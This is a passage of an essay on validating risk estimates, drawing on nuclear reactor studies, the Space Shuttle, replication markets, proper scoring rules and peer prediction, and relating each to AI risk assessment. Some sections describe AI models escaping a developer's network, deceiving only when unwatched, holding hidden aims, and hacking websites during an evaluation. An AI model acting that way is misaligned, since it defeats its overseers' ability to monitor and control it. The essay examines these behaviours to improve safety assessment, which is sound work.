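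Some of the errors they found made reactors look more dangerous than they were. For example, the team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators had done in a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Lewis and colleagues had no way to weigh these errors against the others. They concluded that they couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but that its error range was "greatly understated". In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way of measuring whether they were.

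The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, also reviewed the study. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, EPRI's reviewers agreed with the Lewis group on most issues, but concluded that the study's figures were "most likely quite pessimistic" and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. Two competent reviews of the same method therefore agreed about many of its faults but disagreed about how those faults affected the results.

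The NRC agreed with Lewis. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress in January 1979, the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

### Three Mile Island and the longer record

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A pump failure led to an emergency shutdown. A relief valve then stuck open, and the reactor slowly lost cooling water. The operators, misled by their instruments, switched off pumps they needed.

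In WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team found that small leaks mattered more than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. Lewis and colleagues saw the value of this finding. Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, they complained that the NRC still paid too little attention in its research and rules to small leaks, to the upsets that force a reactor to shut down and to human error. All three played a part in the accident. Rasmussen's team was also right that the containment building could keep most of the radioactivity in. But Bartel points out that the team had not identified the exact sequence of events and had analysed a different make of reactor.

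It is much harder to say whether Rasmussen's probability of core damage, one in 20,000 per reactor-year, was right. The NRC counts Three Mile Island as the only core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at US reactors cooled by ordinary water. If Rasmussen's figure were the true rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be about 17%, so one accident would not be surprising. The NRC calculates that the US record is compatible with any rate from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 per reactor-year, which is from about a fifth of Rasmussen's figure to 16 times it. Decades of US operation have therefore not settled whether the figure was too high or too low, and Lewis's group was right to say that it didn't know.

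The worldwide record looks worse for the estimate, but how much worse depends on what counts as an accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) counts three to five core-damage events: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and either one or three at Fukushima, where three reactors melted in 2011. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight in 15,247 reactor-years, including a 1969 accident in France that melted 50 kilograms of fuel. At a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect fewer than one accident in that many reactor-years.

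The NRC objects to comparisons like these because they treat all reactors as interchangeable, although designs differ and operators have made many improvements since the early accidents. This is again a problem of choosing a reference class, and the objection is fair for WASH-1400, which never claimed that its figure applied to a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's. Raju tries to meet the objection by assuming that safety improves exponentially over time, and still finds it almost impossible to reconcile the accident record with rates as low as manufacturers claim for new designs, such as one in 10 million. But the accidents happened at older reactors. Sornette and colleagues put typical estimates for existing plants at one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. They find the gap between even these estimates and the record "worrisome", but warn that a handful of accidents can't support broad conclusions.

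To get more data, Sornette and colleagues used a list of 99 nuclear incidents that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. Events costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as risk curves from the 1970s implied. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70%, but the share that became very expensive did not noticeably change. They suspect that the trees handle cascades badly, where one failure sets off the next.

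Raju notes that Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once. Lewis's group had named common-cause failures and earthquakes as weak points of such calculations 33 years earlier, before any commercial water-cooled reactor in the US had melted down.

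Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, later judged the study more favorably, calling its frequencies "more or less right" in a 2015 lecture that Bartel quotes and saying that it had captured the important accident sequences. A large NRC study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, got similar results, though it found the plants somewhat safer. That is some reassurance about the inputs, but the 1990 study used the same kind of calculation, so it could have repeated the same mistakes.

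### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of about 1,000 about the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew on a given flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reported their estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100. Management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

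The higher estimate was based on past flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Those flights included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. He wrote that with special care NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000.

NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Officials also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but the engineers themselves judged the Shuttle to be much riskier than the officials did.

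They also treated signs of trouble as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets to a depth of about a third of their radius. Tests had shown that a seal would survive until the damage was a full radius deep, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seals to a bridge beam that had cracked a third of the way through. The seals were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

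NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The table compares the estimates with this record and the nuclear one. The calculations treat accidents as independent, which exaggerates the case against WASH-1400 in the row that counts Fukushima three times.

| Estimate | Record | Chance of a record at least this bad if the estimate was right |
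|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | US: 1 in about 3,840 | 17% |
| Same figure, applied worldwide | Three major accidents in about 15,000 | 4% |
| Same figure, applied worldwide | Raju's list with Fukushima as one: 6 in 15,247 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Same figure, applied worldwide | Raju's full list: 8 in 15,247 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Shuttle engineers, 1 in 100 per flight | 2 in 135 | 39% |
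| Shuttle management, 1 in 100,000 per flight | 2 in 135 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Feynman wrote after *Challenger* was lost, so a fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, on which NASA lost one Shuttle. That result is about 330 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on management's. Someone who began with no preference between the two would end up 99.7% sure of the engineers' figure, even though NASA had since redesigned the boosters. By contrast, humanity's survival to 2030 would barely help anyone choose between the XPT superforecasters and the AI experts.

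The Shuttle is a good case for examining an estimate's method, because anyone who asked where the 1 in 100,000 figure came from could see that it had no basis. It is a weaker case for judging by method alone, because the engineers needed ground truth to produce a better figure. Their estimate agreed with a long record of rockets that had either worked or exploded.

### Several teams and one plant

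Asking several teams to assess the same plant is a quicker check than waiting for accidents. If they give different probabilities for the same accident, they can't all be right, so the spread of their answers shows some of the error even if nobody ever learns the true figure. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an exercise in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia store and the organisers compared their results.

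*Benchmark risk analysis models* describes a Dutch exercise that shows how much risk estimates can differ under good conditions. Participants applied five sets of tools to one imaginary plant, and their results fell largely within a factor of ten of each other. If the highest answer is ten times the lowest, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of three or more, whatever the truth is. The answers differed most where the method for calculating an accident's effects was least settled. Agreement was much better than in earlier exercises, and the organisers doubted that it could improve much more unless the law made everyone follow the standard Dutch handbooks.

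Such a law might well have brought the answers closer together, but it wouldn't have made them more accurate. If everyone who uses the handbook takes the same wrong failure rate for a valve, they will all get the same wrong risk. Because the plant is imaginary, no accident will ever reveal the error.

Estimates can differ far more when people don't share a handbook. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. It is therefore only loosely true that the engineers were right about the Shuttle. Someone who trusted engineers over managers, but asked the manufacturer's engineers, would have heard a figure at least 100 times lower than the consultant's.

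### Has anyone validated the whole calculation?

To validate a risk analysis, rather than check that analysts agree, one would compare its accident rates with what happened. The NRC discourages a simple version of this comparison. It says that its analyses don't predict the future, any more than a gambler who knows that seven is the most likely total of two dice predicts a seven. If the next accident follows a path that the analysts thought unlikely, that one accident doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong. A gambler can roll the dice 1,000 times to find out whether they are loaded, but no single power station will run for long enough to test its own estimate. Recent estimates for 61 US reactors have a median of about one core-damage accident per reactor every 20,000 years, the same as Rasmussen's figure.

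The NRC accepts that a large gap between the estimates and the world record should make analysts re-examine their models. Its better argument for using the numbers is that many decisions require only a comparison. If an operator wants to know whether a third pump would make a plant safer, analysts can run the same model with and without it, and much of the error cancels out because it affects both results. Lewis's group likewise had more confidence in the study's ranking of accidents than in its absolute probabilities, and the accident at Three Mile Island supported that judgment.

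Expert probabilities can match reality closely when there are enough outcomes. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of horse racing, where starting odds agree remarkably well with results over the long run, though the people who set those odds see many races.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

The most direct test of whether people can judge work by reading it comes from the social sciences, where researchers have repeated many published experiments. In the large projects, only 39% to 62% of the findings replicated, meaning that the new experiment also found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reviews four studies in which researchers predicted which findings would replicate. The studies covered 104 findings, of which 41 and 24 came from two psychology projects, 18 from experimental economics and 21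 from social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

The participants first estimated in a survey how likely the findings were to replicate. Then for about two weeks they traded contracts that each paid out if a particular finding replicated, so a contract's price showed how likely the traders as a group thought that replication was. The markets correctly predicted the outcome for about 76 of the 104 findings (73%). The average survey answers were somewhat less accurate.

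Random guessing would be right about half the time. The markets' 73% is more than four standard errors above that, so luck is a very poor explanation. A tougher comparison is with someone who hasn't read the papers but knows how often findings in each project replicate, and always predicts the more common result. At the replication rates above, this person would be right at most 62% of the time, about two standard errors below the markets. Reading the papers therefore seems to have helped, though by less than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

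These researchers were judging more than method. They could see each study's results and ask whether the claim was plausible given everything else they knew about people. They also knew that replications would settle their bets. The replications are imperfect evidence, since a true effect can fail to show up in a new experiment. In SCORE, a later and larger programme, forecasters rated claims from about 3,000 papers, but the organisers planned to check only about 250. The forecasting team therefore partly used surrogate scoring, which scores forecasts without needing the outcomes.

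An accuracy of 73% is also less useful when faults are rare. Suppose readers with this accuracy examine 1,000 safety assessments. If 500 are unsound, about 73% of the assessments they reject will be unsound. If only 10 are unsound, the readers will catch about seven of them and wrongly reject about 267 sound ones, so less than 3% of the rejected assessments will be unsound. We don't know which case is closer to the situation with AI.

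### The failures people remember

Three Mile Island and *Challenger* are famous because something went wrong. Successful launches don't lead to presidential commissions that check the estimates behind them. If we studied only disasters, we would probably find a careless assessment behind many of them, but we wouldn't know how many equally careless assessments came before years of safe operation. Knowing that the outcome was bad also makes the earlier reasoning look worse, as Baron and Hershey found with medical decisions. And people remember the critics who turned out to be right, though other critics of safety cases were wrong, such as those who warned that a particle collider might destroy the Earth.

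This problem affects some of the evidence much less. Lewis's group finished before Three Mile Island, so hindsight about that accident can't have affected its work. The counts of reactor-years and Shuttle flights include all the uneventful ones. The replication projects sampled studies systematically, using criteria set in advance, so they include findings that held up as well as ones that didn't. They deserve the most weight, and Feynman's criticisms deserve less because they came after the explosion.

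Organizations can also withhold their assessments from critics. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission worked on updating an earlier report on the consequences of reactor accidents. The estimated consequences were worse than before because the new reactors were larger, and the commission decided not to publish the update, partly out of concern for public relations. Bartel recounts that a senator asked to see it in 1970 and the commission refused, promising a new study. That study became WASH-1400. AI developers also decide which of their assessments outsiders can read and judge.

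### What carries over to AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting fault trees and event trees to AI. An event tree could start with an AI model trying to copy itself out of a developer's network, and branch at each safeguard that might stop it. The developer would at least have to write down the steps between a dangerous ability and a disaster, which could be as useful as finding out that small leaks mattered.

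Probabilities are harder to estimate for an AI model than for a nuclear plant. Rasmussen's team had blueprints of the plants and failure records for pumps and valves. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint, because a model's internal workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. Developers can measure how often a filter blocks a forbidden request, but the rate may change when users find a new way around it. Unlike a pump, a deceptive model might also fail only when nobody is watching.

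AI systems also change too fast to build up a record. The Shuttle flew for 30 years, and some reactors have run for longer. Anthropic published three risk assessments between February and August 2026, and the models changed in between. People use each model an enormous number of times, but its copies are identical, so a million conversations provide less independent evidence than a million reactor-years at separate plants. If a model has a hidden aim that it acts on only in some rare situation, every copy has that aim, and one situation could lead many copies to act on it at once, much as one wave disabled 12 of the 13 generators at Fukushima.

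Feynman's criticisms are easier to apply to AI because applying them doesn't require failure rates. A reader can ask where a number came from, and whether a developer is treating an unexplained near miss as proof of a safety margin. Anthropic's models hacked real websites during an evaluation without causing a catastrophe, but that was no more evidence of safety than a seal burning only a third of the way through.

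Lewis's questions about common causes also apply to AI risk assessments. Touzet and colleagues say that attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect how one failure makes another more likely, the same kind of mistake Lewis's group found in WASH-1400 in 1978. They also find that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate and not the risk itself.

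## Proper scoring rules for rare, distant and final events

If an assessor gives a probability and the question later resolves, anyone can score the forecast with a simple formula. The two best-known formulas, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, work well for questions like whether it will rain tomorrow. They work much less well for catastrophes, which are rare, may be decades away and may leave nobody to collect a reward for an accurate forecast.

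### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If f is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − y)²

Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, where lower is better. The scale here runs from 0 to 1. Some researchers add the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", which doubles every score, so the scale in the 2014–15 intelligence tournament ran from 0 to 2.

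The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores 0.36 nats if it rains and 1.20 nats if it doesn't. A lower score is again better.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. For the Brier score this takes only a few lines to prove. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the score they expect is

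p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The squared term is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting anything other than p makes the expected score worse.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. One is to score forecasts by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance and reports a probability of f expects a gap of 0.1(1 − f) + 0.9f, or 0.1 + 0.8f. This is smallest when f is zero, so they would do best by reporting zero. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, found a similar fault in a score that an international project had used to rank earthquake forecasts. The score treated forecasters as gamblers who win by giving the actual outcome a higher probability than the average gambler does. If the true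 chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the forecast used for comparison is 0.4%, a forecaster who says zero gets a better average score than one who says 0.1%.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A single average score doesn't show what a forecaster is good at. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into three parts:

average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

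Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty are calculated by putting all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all the forecasts of 20% in another, and so on. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It lowers, and so improves, the score because it reflects the forecaster's ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency. It measures how hard the set of questions was, and the forecaster can't change it.

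"Resolution" here is a skill, unrelated to whether a question has resolved. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) use the less confusing term "discrimination" for their version of it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI models, 100 are deceptive. A test flags 90 of the deceptive models and no honest ones.

| Assessor's forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
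|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for flagged models, 1.1% for the rest | 0 | 0.0801 | 0.0900 | 0.0099 |
| 100% for flagged models, 3% for the rest | 0.0003 | 0.0801 | 0.0900 | 0.0102 |
| 10% for every model | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

The assessor who gives every model 10% is perfectly calibrated but has by far the worst score. The one who says 3% is slightly miscalibrated but scores almost as well as the best. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same split to other proper scores, including the log score.

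Splitting the score into uncertainty, discrimination and calibration error requires many outcomes, including some in which the event happened. If the event never happens, as in any record of extinction forecasts, uncertainty and discrimination are both zero. The whole score is then calibration error, so the lowest forecasts score best.

### Why rare events need so many cases

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. By the formula above, this tenfold error raises the average Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Even a forecaster who knows the true chance will average 0.0099, so the error makes the score less than 1% worse. If the true chance were 50% and the forecaster said 5%, also a tenfold error, the increase would be 2,500 times as large.

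With the log score, the average cost of saying 0.1% is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

This is also the average weight of evidence that each case provides against the 0.1% forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats, so about 210 independent cases would provide that much evidence on average. The expected number of accidents in 210 cases is about two, but there is a 12% chance of none, and a record with no accidents would favour the wrong forecast by nearly 7 to 1.

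Serafini and colleagues did a similar calculation for earthquakes. They set the true chance at 0.1% per case and compared a forecaster who knew this with one who put it at a third of that. After 10,000 cases, the difference in Brier scores would still be too uncertain to choose between them 79% of the time, and the difference in log scores 70% of the time. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples, even with suitable scores.

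If we judge forecasters only on the disasters that occurred, anyone can get a perfect score by always predicting disaster with certainty. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that restricting a proper score to extreme outcomes makes it improper.

The Brier score can also favor a forecast of zero over one that overestimates a small chance. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero scores on average 0.0001 worse than a correct forecast, and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0004 worse, so the person who called the event impossible ranks higher. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from examples like this that the score encourages forecasts close to zero and that nobody should use it to evaluate forecasting systems. This goes a little too far, because someone who believes the chance is 1% still expects a better score from saying so than from saying zero. But the expected gain is only 0.0001,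 which is too small to motivate many people to work harder on their forecasts.

### Quiet years

A company that insures thousands of similar factories might collect 210 cases in a month, but someone forecasting a global catastrophe has only one world to observe and so gets one case a year.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 under the first forecast and 0.999 under the second, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. After ten such years the factor is about 1.09, and someone who began with no preference between the forecasts would be 52% sure of the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe, assuming the risk stays the same, which is not plausible for AI. A single catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold towards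 the higher forecast.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defend forecasting tournaments against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had argued that such tournaments can't assess extreme risks. By their account, critics object that we might have to wait centuries to learn who is well calibrated about extreme events, and even then we would have seen only one run of history. They answer that anyone who decides which risks deserve attention already relies on probabilities, so trying to improve them is worthwhile. The organisers of the US intelligence tournaments deliberately chose questions that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes answer. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their training and selection methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

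Another approach is to ask when a catastrophe will happen instead of whether it will. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies proper rules for scoring such forecasts when observation stops at a fixed date. This approach uses all the evidence from years without a catastrophe. But if observation stops in 2030, the scores can't distinguish two forecasters who agree about every year up to then, even if they disagree completely about the rest of the century.

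### The penalty for "practically impossible"

The two scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster had nearly ruled out.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a billion | just under 1 | 20.7 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Suppose one forecaster always says 1%, and another says "practically impossible" and means one in a billion. Then the event happens. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster falls behind by 0.02 points and needs about 200 cases without the event to catch up. Under the log score, catching up takes about 1,600 such cases, and a forecaster who had said zero could never catch up. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the log score for this reason in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They want forecasters to be afraid of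 wrongly calling an event impossible, and under the Brier score that mistake produces at most a single bad score, which later good scores can offset.

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log score far too harsh because it treats a wrong forecast of zero as "an unforgivable sin", a complaint quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues. They also compare four institutions' forecasts of solar flares. A Korean agency came third on the Brier score, but its average log score was infinite because it had at least once given zero probability to something that then happened. One such forecast makes the average infinite, however good the others are.

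If a catastrophe happens and people survive it, a severe penalty seems right for forecasters who gave it almost no chance. A developer that believes an accident is impossible has no reason to take precautions against it, and good forecasts on other questions won't undo the damage. But a forecaster's whole reputation can then depend on whether they wrote 0.001% or 0.00001%, and few people can defend that choice. For extinction, the penalty makes no difference because nobody would be left to apply it.

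Organisers may want to cap the penalty, but a cap can make the score improper. Suppose the log penalty is capped at 6.9, which is the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the event happens. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% will then expect a better score from saying zero than from being honest. Forbidding forecasts of zero is safer. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI models to forecast events, instructs them never to answer 0 or 1 unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain.

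### Which decisions a score reflects

Both scores are proper, so choosing between them requires some other reason. The best one is what people will use the forecasts for.

Suppose a developer will delay a model if the chance of an accident is above some threshold. The threshold should be 0.1% if an accident would be 999 times as bad as a needless delay, and 50% if the two would be equally bad. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% will lead only developers with thresholds between those two figures to the wrong decision.

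Schervish proved in 1989 that practically every proper score is a sum of the losses at all possible thresholds, with a weight for each. The Brier score weights them equally. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) demonstrates this by charging 2θ for a false alarm at threshold θ and 2(1 − θ) for a missed event. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of f has caused a false alarm at every threshold below f, and adding these up gives

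∫₀ᶠ 2θ dθ = f²

If the event happens, the forecast leads to a miss at every threshold above f, and the losses from these misses add up to (1 − f)². The Brier score is therefore (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't.

The log score instead weights each threshold in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%, so the log score suits people who would act on a risk of one in a thousand. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The Brier score suits people whose decision thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is rarely the case for decisions about catastrophes.

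According to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), virtually any decision problem generates its own proper rule, which scores a forecast by the loss someone would have incurred by trusting it and acting accordingly. A developer with a fixed threshold of 0.1% could score forecasts at that threshold alone, but forecasts of 0.2% and 90% would then always get the same score. The choice of rule doesn't affect the ranking if one forecaster does better at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this when they compared an American agency's solar-flare forecasts with the Korean agency's, so every proper rule would rank the American forecasts higher. When each forecaster does better at some thresholds, the ranking can depend on how much weight the rule gives each threshold, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out for methods of combining forecasts.

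Karger and colleagues report that some scholars would punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Forecasters would then have a reason to report a higher risk than they believe. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by ten when the catastrophe happens, someone who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 9.2%. The reported number would mix how likely the forecaster thinks the catastrophe is with how much the organisers fear it. Karger and colleagues would rather collect honest probabilities and let policymakers allow for the stakes afterwards, for example by acting at a lower threshold.

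### Paying for forecasts nobody may live to see scored

Suppose a tournament promises each forecaster $1,000 times one minus their Brier score on whether humanity will go extinct by 2100. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of f receives $1,000 × (1 − f²). Nobody can be paid if humanity goes extinct, so the most profitable forecast is zero, even for someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely. The log score has the same problem.

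Forecasters have little temptation to lie, because an honest forecast of 3% costs them only 90 cents and most people who enter such a tournament presumably care more about the truth than that. The bigger problem is that the money gives them no reason to spend a week finding out whether 3% should be 1% or 6%.

Delay weakens the incentive even when the event isn't fatal. A payment of $1,000 in 78 years, the time from the XPT to 2100, is worth about $22 today at 5% interest. If the true chance of the event is 1%, a forecaster who reports 1% rather than 0.1% expects to earn eight cents more in 2100, which is worth about a fifth of a cent now.

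The organisers could put the prize money in long-term bonds and appoint a trustee to pay the winners or their heirs. That would reassure forecasters that the money will still exist in 2100, but it wouldn't make them value it more today, and nobody could collect it after human extinction. If forecasters could sell their claims to the prize early, each buyer would have to judge the quality of the forecast, which the score was supposed to measure.

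A bet on extinction works better if the sceptic pays first. The sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum in ten years if the world still exists. Both can enjoy the money while they are alive, and the terms they accept are evidence of what they believe. At 5% interest, the worried person breaks even by repaying about $181 if the chance of extinction within the ten years is 10%, $164.53 if it is 1%, and $163.05 if it is 0.1%. So the bet can reveal a large disagreement, but the repayments for 1% and 0.1% differ by only $1.48, which is about the effect of changing the interest rate from 5% to 5.1%. The sceptic also risks not being repaid, especially by someone who doesn't expect to be alive when the money is due.

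Traders in a market don't have to wait until 2100, because they can buy a contract today and sell it next year if the price has risen. This can work for a survivable disaster, as long as people expect the courts and the currency to survive too. But if a contract pays $1 when humanity goes extinct, the payout will never be worth anything to its owner, so a trader should buy it only to resell it. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays in every world where anyone can spend a dollar. It should therefore trade at the same price as an ordinary bond that matures on the same date, and we can't learn anything about extinction by comparing the two prices. The price of either contract would mostly reflect what traders expect other traders to pay, so using it is closer to scoring forecasts against one another than against the truth.

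### Getting people to state tiny probabilities

A proper score rewards people for reporting what they believe, but they may not have a definite belief about whether a risk is one in 100,000 or one in 100 million. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a research plan written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked about them. One of the institute's staff also wrote, in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, that the team was surprised by how much the public's estimates depended on whether the survey asked for percentages or odds. The commenter expected a smaller effect on the XPT's experts, who had mostly thought about the questions before, and on its superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

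The evidence is more encouraging for probabilities that are small but not tiny. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts off makes them less accurate, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasting mass atrocities. Precision helped most with very small probabilities, but Friedman's example is the difference between 5% and 2%, and both are far larger than one in 100,000.

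Karger and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid asking directly for tiny probabilities. The first is to break a catastrophe into steps. Someone who can't judge a 0.1% risk may be able to estimate that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of being built, that it would then have a 10% chance of escaping, and that an escape would have a 5% chance of leading to disaster. The product of these figures, 0.1%, is the risk of disaster only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The second is to fix the probability and ask for the outcome, such as the number of deaths that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded.

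Morris proposes asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, and testing them in simulated worlds where the organisers know the true probabilities. Forecasters' ability to distinguish tiny probabilities matters for policy, because some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments should treat both as 0.001%. Stan Pinsent, a reader, replied that the errors probably go mostly one way, since people who mean 0.000001% are more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse. If so, that policy would exaggerate many risks.

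The choice of score can change which models look better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast events in a computer strategy game, where empires grow quickly and sometimes collapse. The more capable models got better Brier scores on questions such as "will the treasury be larger than it was?" But when Merrill and colleagues asked for a range of possible values and scored the whole range, the more capable models did worse at long horizons. They had extended the growth too far, so the top of their range was much too high when an empire collapsed.

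The pattern also appeared in real data on measles, house prices and hyperinflation. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the full range of outcomes alongside yes-or-no questions, because a single cut-off can hide errors of this size.

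## Scoring forecasts when no answer arrives

Proper scoring rules compare a forecast with an outcome, so they don't help us judge forecasts of extinction by 2100 or claims that a model is hiding its aims. Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. Most of their methods are forms of peer prediction, which scores each person's report against other people's reports.

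The obvious danger is that forecasters will guess what others will say instead of reporting what they believe. John Maynard Keynes described this problem in 1936. He imagined a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible reader ignores their own taste and picks the faces they expect others to pick, while the others do the same. Peer prediction can only work if its rules make honesty a better strategy.

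### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two people whenever their answers match. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) explain in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that this rule brings out only what everyone already knows, because anyone with unusual evidence earns more by leaving it out of their answer.

Suppose 20% of AI models have a hidden aim, and two reviewers read separate samples of one model's transcripts. A reviewer finds a warning sign in 60% of samples from models with a hidden aim and in 10% of samples from other models. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who finds a sign should think there is a 60% chance that the model has a hidden aim, but only a 40% chance that the other reviewer also found a sign. If the reviewers are paid for matching, the reviewer who found a sign therefore has a financial incentive to report "clean".

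Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 with the method that gave peer prediction its name. The organiser treats each reviewer's report as a forecast of the other's report. In this example, "warning sign" counts as a 40% forecast that the other reviewer will report a sign, and "clean" counts as a 15% forecast. The organiser then scores the forecast with a proper rule such as the Brier score. Because a reviewer who saw a sign believes the probability is 40%, and one who saw none believes it is 15%, each expects the best score from telling the truth, provided the other reviewer does too.

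To set those percentages, the organiser has to know how common hidden aims are and how often they show. Nobody knows this for deceptive AI models. The reviewers can also get a better score by cheating. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.15 if both are honest and 0.0225 if both say "clean" every time without reading anything. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone. Later designs reduce the reward for such empty agreement, usually by comparing people's reports across many similar tasks.

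### Bayesian truth serum

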